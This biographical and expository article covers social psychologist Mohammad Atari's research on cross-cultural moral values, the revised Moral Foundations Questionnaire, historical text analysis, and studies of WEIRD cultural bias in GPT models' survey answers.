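# Mohammad Atari: career, research on culture and morality, and work on the values of language models

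## Career and collaborators

Mohammad Atari is a social psychologist who studies how moral values differ between cultures and how they change over time. He is an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he directs the Culture and Morality Lab. In much of his work, he asks people in many countries what they consider right and wrong, or measures moral concerns in texts. AI researchers know him mainly for *Which Humans?* (2023), in which he and his colleagues gave a GPT model survey questions written for people and found that its answers most resembled those of Western populations.

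A GPT model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a large language model, which produces text by predicting it. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. The program predicts each piece from the ones before it, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct piece slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the program can continue almost any text plausibly. Companies then train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies, until it behaves like an assistant.

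A language model's answer to whether most people can be trusted depends on its training text and what its raters liked, not on a poll. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, which covers a later study by Atari's group, explains the concern that this text leans heavily towards Western perspectives. When a model has little information about a society, it tends to fill the gap with patterns from the text it has most of. Cultural psychologists are well placed to check whether and how badly this happens, because they routinely compare answers from different populations.

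Psychologists had already found a similar problem in their own data. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out that behavioural scientists routinely made claims about human beings in general from samples drawn entirely from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. They compared findings from different populations and argued that researchers could not safely assume that people everywhere were much alike in whatever was under study, or that Westerners were typical. Populations varied a good deal, and WEIRD people were often at one extreme, so the people psychologists studied most were a poor basis for generalising about everyone else.

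The WEIRD label is rough, because no country is uniform and societies are WEIRD to different degrees. Atari and his coauthors therefore tend to write about "less WEIRD" societies. In 2020 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues turned the contrast into a scale of cultural distance, usually measured from the United States.

### Doctoral work at USC

By May 2018 Atari was at the University of Southern California, working in a laboratory led by Morteza Dehghani. That month Atari, Dehghani and Graham (2018) presented a poster, *Sex Differences in Moral Foundations*, at the Association for Psychological Science convention in San Francisco. The poster used evidence from 67 countries to examine how culture affects the moral differences between men and women. Its title refers to moral foundations theory, which Jesse Graham, of the University of Utah, helped develop.

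Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first described moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain how morality could vary so much between societies while the same few themes kept recurring. Atari and Haidt, who is now at New York University, later set out its four main claims in *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, an essay for the British team of that long-running international survey. The first claim is that people are born with a rough draft of a moral mind, and the second is that their culture edits it. The third is that moral judgments arrive as gut feelings, and the reasons mostly come afterwards. The fourth, pluralism, is that people have several kinds of moral intuition, which Haidt and Joseph called foundations, because living together posed several different problems over the course of human evolution.

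The original version of moral foundations theory had five foundations, each paired with its opposite: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation. Researchers call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they help hold a group together.

Purity is probably the hardest of these for a secular Western reader to recognise as morality. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues give an example from research that Richard Shweder and colleagues published in 1987. Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so broke rules about "death pollution". Since this hurts and cheats nobody, a psychologist who counts only harm and fairness as moral concerns would have to classify the rule as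 custom, and would misdescribe how the people who keep it think. The theory's pluralism conflicts with the attempts of many Western philosophers and psychologists to reduce morality to a single value, usually justice or care.

It also leaves the theory with an awkward question, namely how many foundations there are. Its founders never insisted on five. In 2013 Graham and colleagues proposed tests that a candidate should pass:

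- people commonly invoke it when judging others whose actions do not affect them;
- violations set off an automatic emotional reaction;
- it appears widely across cultures, though not necessarily in all of them;
- there is evidence that people are innately prepared to learn it;
- a well-supported evolutionary explanation for it already exists.

These leave room for argument, and Atari, Haidt, Graham, Dehghani and others have since changed the list by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality.

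In 2011, Graham and colleagues also published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which uses 30 questions to score respondents on each foundation. Researchers used it in hundreds of studies, and in the United States they repeatedly found that conservatives scored higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, while liberals scored slightly higher on care and fairness. But Atari and colleagues point out that even its early comparison of Eastern and Western participants relied on people who had found an American-run academic website and answered in English. The theory's founders wanted to explain cultural variation but had tested the theory mostly on WEIRD participants.

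Dehghani came to psychology from computer science, the subject of his 2009 doctorate at Northwestern University. USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California's college of letters, arts and sciences, lists him as a professor of both subjects. When the Society for Personality and Social Psychology asked what students hoping for a similar career should do, he recommended taking as many statistics and computer science classes as they could.

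His group specialised in finding moral concerns in large amounts of text. People first label a sample of messages by the foundations each one expresses. A program learns from this sample which patterns of language go with which foundation, and the researchers then run it over far more text than anyone could label by hand. In 2019 the group, including Atari, published one such labelled collection of about 35,000 tweets. This work is part of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language and that also produced the language models Atari later tested.

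Two studies from 2021 combined computing with psychology. Atari led the first, on hate speech. The team analysed posts on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and found that users whose moral profile matched that of their immediate group were more likely to spread hate speech. They saw the same pattern in a Reddit forum called "Incels", whose members blame women for their own lack of sexual partners. The posts alone could not show that shared morals cause hate speech, since hateful people may simply seek each other out. So the team added three experiments that led participants to believe others in their group shared their moral views. According to USC's *Hate speech on social media is fueled by users' shared moral concerns* (2021), Americans who believed this of other Americans became more willing to "fight and die" for their country. This makes a causal explanation more credible,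 although the finding concerns only what people said they would do.

The second study, with Joe Hoover as first author, covered more than 3,100 US counties. Hoover, Atari, Dehghani and colleagues found more hate groups per capita in counties where people put more weight on the binding foundations. Little can be inferred about individual residents from county averages, and the team also surveyed more than 2,200 people. Those who scored higher on binding values tended to see hateful acts against groups such as Muslims as more justified. Some questions used invented groups to test whether the link depended on a real target. USC Dornsife's *A group’s moral values may help determine the likelihood of hate-motivated acts* (2021) describes Atari as a doctoral candidate in social psychology. He gave the team's explanation that people often commit acts of hate because they believe an outsider has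 done something morally wrong and deserves punishment.

### Harvard and historical psychology

That description dates from late July 2021. By mid-December USC had reported that Atari had recently defended his doctorate and moved to Harvard, so he most likely defended in the second half of that year. At Harvard he was a postdoctoral fellow on the Historical Psychology Project, working with Jonathan Schulz and with Joseph Henrich, who was first author on the 2010 WEIRD paper.

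The post was in the Department of Human Evolutionary Biology. Henrich's work connects to social psychology because his field is cultural evolution, the study of how learned beliefs, norms and practices spread and change. The field starts from the observation that people learn most of what they know from others and copy selectively, tending to imitate those who are successful or admired and to go along with the majority. Practices that attract more imitators become more common, and a practice that helps a group grow or outcompete its neighbours can spread along with the group. Over many generations, this can produce elaborate institutions that nobody designed. The theory deliberately resembles natural selection, but a large difference is that people can pick up a cultural trait from a stranger and drop it within a lifetime.

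Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan's WEIRD critique had argued that Western populations were unusual but left open how they became so. Cultural evolution offered Atari a possible answer. On Henrich's account, moral psychology and institutions shape each other over centuries. Atari and Haidt applied this idea to politics in their essay for UK WVS, arguing that an occupying army can establish democratic institutions much more easily than the moral norms those institutions depend on.

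Such claims concern the past, so researchers cannot test them by giving people questionnaires, but they can study surviving texts. Atari's training at USC was useful for this work. If a program can detect concerns about loyalty or purity in a tweet, a similar one might detect them in a chronicle or a letter, provided researchers can account for words whose meanings have shifted. Atari and Henrich made the case for this approach in *Historical psychology* (2023). They continued to collaborate after the fellowship ended, publishing *The chronospatial revolution in psychology* with Schulz in 2025. Harvard University's *Current Lab Members* page for Henrich's group has continued to list Atari under his later title of assistant professor.

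### The Culture and Morality Lab

Atari joined the psychology faculty at UMass Amherst in fall 2023 (UMass Amherst, 2023). That October, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gave him its SAGE Emerging Scholar Award for early-career researchers. The Association for Psychological Science has also named him a Rising Star, a designation for members in the earliest stages of their research careers after the doctorate (UMass Amherst, *Mohammad Atari Receives ‘Rising Star’ Designation From Association for Psychological Science*).

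The Culture and Morality Lab has three lines of research, which follow fairly closely from Atari's earlier collaborations. The first examines how and why psychology varies between societies and over historical time, and continues the work with Henrich and Schulz. The second is about moral pluralism, especially how the values that help large groups cooperate can also justify violence against outsiders. In a Harvard University profile, Atari describes this as an interest in how morality binds people together but also "blinds" them into "us" and "them". The third line is computational and has changed the most. When Atari arrived, UMass Amherst described it as developing and using computer methods, mainly natural language processing, to answer questions in social psychology. The university now says the lab also tests whether AI models fairly represent the range of moral values that people hold,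 or flatten and stereotype it.

Both uses continue and require people with different training. Sales (2025) reports in a profile of the lab that its projects involve economists, computer scientists and biologists as well as social psychologists.

The profile's subject was Aliah Zewail, then a second-year doctoral student, who has led part of the AI work. Zewail is first author of *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which reports that the models portray non-Western populations as less morally concerned than they are. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* names Atari as corresponding author. The other authors are Alexandra Figueroa, a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and Graham, who by then had been publishing with Atari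 for years. Zewail also has a project closer to Henrich's interests, on morality in the Middle East and North Africa and how democratic norms evolve there. A National Science Foundation graduate fellowship is supporting it, according to UMass Amherst (2026).

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) presented *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* at the Association for Psychological Science meeting in Barcelona in May 2026. The study compared language models' estimates of national moral norms with answers from people in those countries. Atari and Graham had presented a comparison of countries based entirely on people's answers at the association's 2018 convention.

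## Studies of people and their texts

### Moral values in Iran

In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) applied moral foundations theory to Iran, a Muslim-majority country that moral psychologists had seldom studied. In six studies with 1,945 participants, they tested a Persian translation of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1), compared Iranian answers with American ones, and interviewed Iranians about their values in case the questionnaire had missed any.

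The comparison with Americans failed, for a reason that matters in all research of this kind. Psychologists cannot observe a concern like loyalty directly. They assume that it shows up in a person's answer to a question roughly like this:

answer = τ + λ × concern + error

Here λ is how steeply the answer rises as the concern gets stronger, and τ is the level the answer starts from. A questionnaire has measurement invariance between two countries if the same questions group together under the same concerns in both, and each question has the same λ and τ in both. Suppose Iranians and Americans care equally about loyalty, but the Persian wording of every loyalty question draws answers half a point higher. Anyone comparing the raw averages would then report a cultural difference that does not exist.

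Atari and colleagues report in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* that the MFQ-1 failed all three tests between Iran and the United States, so researchers cannot compare the raw scores directly. The problem was partly translation. The team struggled, for example, to find good Persian wording for a statement about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural". The pattern of answers also differed. In the American data, care and fairness formed one group and loyalty, authority and purity another, while in Iran all five were much more tightly connected.

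Nejat and Hatami (2019) were less critical of the Persian MFQ-1 after giving it to three Iranian samples. They found the fit of the five foundations acceptable and the questionnaire's flaws no worse than those reported from other cultures. These findings do not justify comparing Iranians' scores with Americans', since a questionnaire can work tolerably within each of two countries and still not give comparable scores.

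The interviews pointed to a set of values that the MFQ-1 has no questions about. Iranians call it *Qeirat*, and it means guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. Atari, Graham and Dehghani argued that it is an additional moral foundation in Iran. In their view, people everywhere have similar psychological systems, but these produce different moral structures in different surroundings. The theory describes what people treat as moral, so calling Qeirat a foundation does not mean approving of it. The word also covers a possessiveness that Iranian men have traditionally had to show towards the women in their families.

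Another team, Razavi and colleagues (2023), described the same thing rather differently in *Gheirat as a Complex Emotional Reaction to Relational Boundary Violations*, which studied 1,107 Iranian adults through interviews, surveys and an experiment. They treat gheirat (the same word, spelled differently) as a reaction people have when someone threatens those close to them, a partner betrays them, or an outsider intrudes on a family relationship. Pooya Razavi and coauthors explain in the Association for Psychological Science's *Complexities and Lessons in Researching Culture-Specific Experiences* why the team refused to start from honor or jealousy. English has no direct translation of the word, and researchers who assume it is a kind of honor will tend to measure only the part that resembles honor.

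A value and an emotional reaction can go together, as moral foundations theory expects. It is harder to say whether Qeirat meets the theory's other criteria, which include appearing widely across cultures and having some evidence of innate preparation. Atari seems to have grown more cautious. In 2023 he and his colleagues listed the Iranian finding, under the name "honor", among candidate foundations on which researchers had not agreed, and left it out of their new questionnaire.

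### The revised questionnaire

Similar problems appeared outside Iran. Iurino and Saucier (2018), in *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, found that a short form of the MFQ-1 did not support meaningful comparisons between those countries. They also noted that in the data behind the original questionnaire, 80% of participants were American, 87% were white, and the average participant had finished college. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reported a more favourable result, recovering the five foundations across 30 societies, although individual questions were tied to their foundations more strongly in some places than in others. Even this result implies only that people in different societies may organise morality in similar ways, not that their scores are on the same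 scale.

Atari, Haidt, Graham, Dehghani and two others therefore wrote a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, from scratch. Their main change to the theory was to divide fairness into equality and proportionality, which means reward according to effort or merit. Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and other researchers had found that a concern for proportionality was distinct from the original five foundations. The MFQ-1 mixed the two. Someone who wants everybody to earn the same and someone who wants hard workers to earn more can both sincerely say that they value fairness. The two concerns are also not opposite ends of one scale, because many people want both to reward merit and to reduce inequality.

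In the first study, the team tested 116 candidate statements on 3,360 participants and cut them to 50 in three rounds. Each round included people from at least two countries so that no single culture would set the standard. Participants came from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. The team had planned on 200 Iranians but stopped at 100 because economic sanctions prevented them from paying participants. In the second study, 3,902 people in 19 more nations answered the 50 statements, and the team kept the best 36, six for each foundation. In the third, the team checked the new scores against other psychological scales with 1,410 people, mostly American, with some from India and Canada. The three studies covered 25 populations in total.

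To compare the 19 nations, the researchers used Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure of cultural distance, which adapts a statistic from population genetics. Geneticists calculate how much of the variation in genes lies between two populations, as opposed to within them. Muthukrishna's team did the same with answers to the World Values Survey. A distance of 0 means that two populations answer identically, and 1 is the maximum. Measured from the United States, New Zealand came out at 0.053, Japan at 0.115 and Egypt at 0.234. Five of the 19 nations had no distance score. (Atari later used the same measure to interpret a GPT model's answers.)

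The table shows the results for cultural distance and measurement invariance. Each foundation has 114 values of τ, one for each of six questions in 19 nations. The researchers treated a foundation as comparable across nations if no more than 25% of these values were non-invariant.

| Foundation | Values of τ out of line | Correlation with distance from the US |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 0.16 |
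| Equality | 21.9% | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | 0.18 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | 0.25 |
| Authority | 16.7% | 0.15 |
| Purity | 39.5% | 0.43 |

Purity has by far the strongest link with cultural distance, and Atari and colleagues call purity and loyalty the least WEIRD of the foundations. But purity is the only foundation that missed the threshold, and loyalty only just met it. The statement that performed worst was about treating the human body like a temple. Egyptians averaged 4.19 on purity on a five-point scale and the Irish 2.51, a gap so large that it is probably real, though its exact size is much less certain.

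All 36 statements also run in the same direction, so people who readily agree with statements will score high on everything. Less WEIRD populations did score higher on all six foundations. But Japan, which is further from the United States than most of the nations with a distance score, had the lowest average on every foundation except purity. The Japanese may moralise less than other people, or they may just be reluctant to say that a statement describes them extremely well.

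The researchers also drew a network of the foundations for each nation, linking two foundations if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, once the remaining four are taken into account. In the United States, Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations a second. Peru's network split differently, with equality and purity together, and in the other 16 nations all six foundations formed a single cluster. The familiar division between "individualizing" and "binding" values therefore looks more like a feature of some Western populations than of human morality. Similarly, people's views on equality and merit were almost unrelated in Belgium (a correlation of −0.04) but tended to rise together in the United Arab Emirates (0.47).

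This is a stronger kind of cultural difference than a gap between averages, because a country's morality can't be described by six average scores alone. When the connections between scores also differ, what a person's view on one moral question suggests about their other views depends on where they live. Atari told PsyPost in *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) that "the nature of morality might vary from one culture to another". The later tests of AI models against moral foundations scores have the same problem.

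### Objections to the theory

Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, gathered the main criticisms of moral foundations theory and added that no five-foundation model had ever fitted answers to the MFQ-1 well. In the original American data, the fit was 0.824 on a common index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Zakharin and Bates built a seven-foundation model that did fit, and it held up in four further samples, including American, Australian and Chinese ones. It keeps care and fairness whole, splits loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separates purity from sanctity.

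Two teams saw the same poor fit and revised the theory differently. One split fairness, while the other split loyalty and purity but not fairness. This difference should worry the theory's supporters more than the poor fit itself, because it suggests that the list of foundations depends a good deal on which questions psychologists write.

Atari and colleagues answer that the theory's founders had expected later work to divide some of the foundations. Besides statistics, they support splitting fairness into equality and proportionality with evidence that people react quickly and emotionally to violations of both, that both concerns emerge early in childhood, and that researchers have found both in many cultures and, to some extent, in other primates. The third study confirmed 17 of its 18 predictions about how scores on the new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, would relate to other scales, and across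 30 outcomes the MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variation on average, compared with 30% for the MFQ-1.

This is a good defence of having several foundations and of dividing fairness, but a weaker one of having exactly six. When the team required each question to measure only one foundation, the fit across the 19 nations was 0.896, short of the standard that Zakharin and Bates applied to the older questionnaire. A looser model, which let questions relate to several foundations at once, met that standard comfortably, at 0.979. Some studies that Zakharin and Bates review also suggest that people adopt moral values to match their politics. The new data do not resolve this objection, because a survey that questions everyone only once cannot show which comes first.

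The samples also have limits. Participants matched their countries in age and gender, but all were online and educated enough to complete a long survey, and none came from small communities that farm or forage for their own food. Kenyans and Nigerians answered in English. The paper lists Spanish as the language of the Moroccan sample, though few Moroccans speak it. The participants were probably more WEIRD than their compatriots, so the study may understate how much morality varies.

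Trager and Atari (2025), in *The immorality of too much money*, used the MFQ-2 to study how 4,351 people in 20 nations judge excessive wealth. According to UMass Amherst's *Mohammad Atari Co-authors Study on How Different Cultures Judge Excessive Wealth* (2025), respondents mostly thought it only mildly wrong, with the strongest objections in Russia, Switzerland and Ireland and the weakest in Peru, Argentina and Mexico. People who cared more about equality or purity condemned it more. However, the study measured condemnation with a single question about having "too much money", and respondents had to decide how much that was.

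### Morality in everyday talk

People may also not know the answers to a questionnaire, and better wording cannot fix that. For *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked 581 Americans how much of their conversation touched on morality. The average estimate was 21.5%. The researchers then studied recordings of 542 other Americans, made by a phone app that captured brief snatches of sound several times an hour. At least three trained assistants read each of the 50,961 transcripts, and they found moral content in 4.7%. In a third study, the researchers used a computer to analyze 111,886 Facebook posts by 3,822 people and found moral content in 2.2%.

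The assistants defined morality broadly enough to count a snippet of somebody saying "Ew" at something disgusting. With a stricter definition, the figure would have been even lower.

The gap between estimates and recordings is harder to interpret, because participants estimated how many conversations touched on morality, while the assistants counted snippets. An hour's talk about a divorce might include five minutes on who betrayed whom. The participant would rightly count it as a conversation that touched on morality, but most snippets from it would contain nothing moral. This could explain much of the difference, though some estimates came from asking what conversations were mainly about, and those were high too. The people recorded were also an unusual mixture: healthy adults in Atlanta taking part in a meditation study, breast cancer patients and their partners, recently separated adults,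 and people over 65. Still, the study is a useful warning for anyone who works with texts, because memory, speech and Facebook yielded three different estimates of how much morality figures in American life, and a historian usually has only one kind of record.

### Questionnaires for texts

Labelling 50,000 transcripts by hand takes a trained team, who must start again for each new concept. Atari, Ali Omrani and Dehghani proposed a cheaper method in *Contextualized construct representation* (2023). Psychologists have spent decades writing and testing questionnaire statements for all sorts of traits and values, and the method reuses those statements as a definition of what to look for in a text:

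1. The researcher chooses a questionnaire, for instance the six loyalty statements of the MFQ-2.
2. A language model converts each statement into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train such models to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.
3. The same model converts each passage of the text into a vector.
4. The researcher calculates how closely the passage's vector lines up with that of each statement, and takes the average.

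The measure in the last step is cosine similarity. For a passage *t* and a statement *q*,

cos(*t*, *q*) = (*t* · *q*) / (‖*t*‖ ‖*q*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the vectors, so that only their directions count. With *k* statements, the score of the passage is

score(*t*) = [cos(*t*, *q*₁) + cos(*t*, *q*₂) + … + cos(*t*, *q*ₖ)] / *k*

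For example, if the vectors have only two numbers, with (1, 2) for the passage and (2, 1) and (1, 2) for the statements, the similarities are 0.8 and 1, and the score is 0.9.

Older programs counted words from a list, so they missed a passage about standing by one's friends if it never used a word like "loyal". The newer method can catch it because the model represents whole sentences in context. However, texts with similar vectors can still disagree. A writer who argues that nobody owes loyalty to their country may score high on loyalty because that is still the subject. The method is therefore more reliable for measuring how much a text is concerned with something than for determining which side its author took.

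Yuqi Chen, Sixuan Li, Ying Li and Atari adapted the method to classical Chinese in *Surveying the Dead Minds*, presented in 2024 at EMNLP, a leading natural language processing conference. Chinese scholars and officials wrote in classical Chinese for about two thousand years, and it differs enough from modern Chinese that ordinary models handle it poorly. The team collected historical passages on psychological themes and used them to train existing models further, pulling the vectors of related passages together and pushing those of unrelated ones apart. They then measured values such as traditionalism, collectivism and the strength of social norms. Their method outperformed older techniques based on single-word vectors in every task, and outperformed asking GPT-4 directly in most. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the second comparison may well come out differently today. More important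 for historians, the team also checked their scores against evidence from outside the texts.

### Historical psychology

In *Historical psychology*, Atari and Henrich explain the purpose of such measurements. Psychologists have learned to doubt that a finding about American students holds in Egypt or Japan, but they have been slower to ask whether it would have held in America in 1800. If culture shapes how people think, and culture changes, then studies of living people cover only a narrow period, however many countries they include. *The chronospatial revolution in psychology* considers time and place together and treats variation across both as something psychologists should explain.

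In 2019 Schulz, Henrich and colleagues reported that populations that spent longer under the medieval Western Church, which banned marriage between cousins and other relatives, are more individualistic and less conformist today.

The problem that Atari met in Iran is harder to solve with old texts. Researchers can test whether a statement works the same way in Persian and English by asking Iranians and Americans to respond to it and comparing the patterns of their answers, but they cannot ask an eleventh-century official to respond to a statement about loyalty. They can check the scores against what the official is known to have done, though such records are incomplete.

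Most people in history left no writing. Educated men wrote most of the texts that survive, and later generations copied what they thought worth keeping. If the measured concern for authority falls over three centuries, people may have become less deferential, or merchants may have started writing alongside officials. Researchers can partly guard against this by comparing texts of the same kind by writers of similar rank. This improves the history of officials, but it still can't show what their servants thought.

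## Language models answering for themselves: "Which Humans?"

Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaire as many times as they like. By 2023 psychologists and computer scientists were giving these models many kinds of tests and comparing the results with those of "humans". OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described human-level performance on some professional and academic tests. The economist John Horton called language models implicit computational models of humans, and another team reported that GPT-3 had a personality and values much like those of human samples. People who knew the WEIRD critique would have recognized the mistake of treating a narrow group of people as representative of humans in general.

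Atari and Xue wrote *Which Humans?* with Peter Park, Damián Blasi and Joseph Henrich to find out which people a GPT model resembled. They thank Frank Kassanits for suggesting the topic. Rebecca Johnson and coauthors had already reported in March 2022 that GPT-3 tended to give American framings of cultural questions, but Atari's team could compare a model with dozens of nations at once.

The main text of *Which Humans?* calls the model simply "GPT". Johnson's doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which reviews similar studies, lists it as GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT. Atari and colleagues released the paper in September 2023 on PsyArXiv, a psychology preprint server. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal since, and Henrich's website still lists it as a preprint.

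### Placing GPT among the nations

The human answers came from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022, mostly through interviews in people's homes. After cleaning, the data covered 94,278 people in 65 nations. The researchers asked GPT the survey's questions and collected 1,000 responses to each, roughly the size of a national sample. They kept 262 variables and treated GPT as one more country.

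GPT's responses vary because the program chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones. A thousand responses give a good estimate of its average answer, but because they all come from one program, they are not equivalent to answers from a thousand people with different lives.

The team first grouped the countries by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar cases or groups until all are connected. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group containing Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Separate analyses of six sets of questions gave similar results, with GPT particularly close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

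The paper's best-known number comes from a different calculation with two steps. For each nation *c*, the researchers correlated GPT's average answers with that nation's average answers, across all the questions:

similarity(*c*) = corr(GPT's answers, answers of nation *c*)

They then took these similarity scores and correlated them, across nations, with cultural distance from the United States, the measure that Atari had already used with the MFQ-2:

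*r* = corr(similarity, cultural distance) = −.70

This second step covers the 49 nations that had a distance score. The further a nation is culturally from the United States, the less its answers resemble GPT's. The correlation is −.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. The result barely changed when the team used ranks instead of raw values (−.72), and it remained significant when they allowed for similarities between neighbouring countries.

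An invented example with three questions shows what the first step measures.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Correlation with GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Country A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Country B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.99 |

Country B's answers are high where GPT's are low, and vice versa, so its score is close to -1. Country A's answers are all 0.1 lower than GPT's, but it still scores a perfect 1 because correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, not how high they are. "Similarity" here therefore means that GPT and a population are relatively high and low on the same questions, even if their answers differ on all of them.

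The finding does not depend on this one measure. The team also mapped the countries using the ordinary distance between their answers, which does reflect differences in level, and GPT was again among the Western countries.

### Word pairs and self-descriptions

Two smaller tests measured something other than opinions. One was the triad task, in which a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that are most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic thinking to pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, and holistic thinking to pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. WEIRD people choose the analytic pair more often than most other people do. The researchers ran 20 of these triads through GPT 1,100 times and compared the results with those of 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in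 the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Almost all the human data came from volunteers on yourmorals.org, a research website, so the samples are probably more WEIRD than their countries' populations. The exception was the Mapuche, an indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, whom researchers interviewed in person. The task records only which pair GPT produced. People may choose hair and beard because they habitually sort things into categories, but a program trained on text could produce the same pair through a different process.

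The second test adapts an old exercise in which people complete sentences beginning "I am". WEIRD people tend to mention their own traits, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. Atari and colleagues instead asked GPT 1,100 times for ten ways in which "an average person may choose to identify themselves". It mostly gave personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working. Most people in the world are not WEIRD, so this is a poor description of the average person. However, asking in English how people "choose" to identify themselves may invite that kind of answer, and the human participants were asked to describe themselves, not an average person.

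### Culture, wealth and training data

One country must be closest to GPT even if GPT is not much like any of them, so the researchers checked for this with principal components analysis, which combines questions that vary together into a smaller number of dimensions. On the first two dimensions, which cover 34.3% of the variation, the result was the same as before. On the third and fourth, GPT was an outlier from every nation. Its answers were closer to Americans' than to Ethiopians', but they still differed from Americans'. The abstract accordingly calls GPT's responses an outlier compared with the human data, which people tend to leave out when they summarise the paper as showing that AI has American values.

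It is also unclear how much of the pattern reflects culture. The similarity scores correlated at .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, at .85 with GDP per person, and at .69 with the share of people online. Atari and colleagues present these figures as support, since WEIRD countries are rich and developed by definition. But the first two correlations are stronger than the one with cultural distance, so it could equally be that GPT answers like people in rich countries, whatever their culture.

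In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2025. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 to answer 47 questions from the same survey and compared its answers with those from 64 countries and territories. They measured how much one distribution of answers would have to change to match the other, so their comparison does reflect differences in the level of the answers. They then scored each place separately on the five parts of WEIRD. Each part was associated with a better match to the model when considered alone, but only Rich and Western still mattered once the researchers controlled for the others, and Rich mattered more. The model also matched East Asia and Russia fairly well, so non-Western places are not always badly represented.

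Henrich has argued against treating the letters of WEIRD separately, because he and his coauthors meant the acronym to raise awareness, not to serve as a five-part theory. His objection is a fair warning against reading too much into any one letter, but it doesn't justify the stronger interpretation of *Which Humans?*, because wealth and Western culture still overlap heavily in the data behind the −.70 correlation.

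Atari and colleagues attribute the bias to training data. People outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be online or literate, English dominates the internet, and AI companies can collect some countries' writing more easily than others'. They suggest a variant of the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out": "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They also point to the people whose feedback developers use to make models less offensive, since societies disagree about what is offensive.

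This is plausible, but the study did not test it. A proper test would train the same kind of model on different mixtures of text and see whether its answers changed. Qi and colleagues ran a weaker test, using internet statistics as a stand-in for each country's share of the training text. The match was no better for countries with more internet users, but it was better for countries with more internet freedom. Internet freedom accounted for part of the bias towards rich and Western countries, perhaps because people under censorship write less of what they think. Most of the bias remained unexplained. Companies publish so little about their training text or their raters that outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two is responsible.

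### Context and wording

GPT answered the World Values Survey without being told which country to answer for, and it might have answered quite differently if it had been. Qi and colleagues also tested this by telling the model to answer as an average person in a particular country. The match improved only slightly, and the bias towards rich and Western countries shrank but did not disappear, so missing context is at most part of the explanation. The default answers still matter because many people use chatbots without stating their nationality.

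Wording is a more serious problem. Johnson found that an early Google model gave conflicting answers about family depending on whether the question contained "important" or "unimportant". Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested such effects more systematically on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions with data from 15 countries and changed only the presentation, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

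Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model ranked countries when it had to favour one over another, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that every time.

These results weaken any claim in *Which Humans?* about a single question, or about whether GPT is closer to Uruguay or to Canada. The robustness checks in the paper's main text vary the statistics but not the phrasing. However, random shifts in the answers would normally weaken a pattern across 49 nations, and it is hard to see how they could produce a correlation of −.70. The use of 262 variables also helps, because Khan and colleagues found that a few cultural dimensions are a poor guide to the rest but that results become more stable as more are added. They also say that their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

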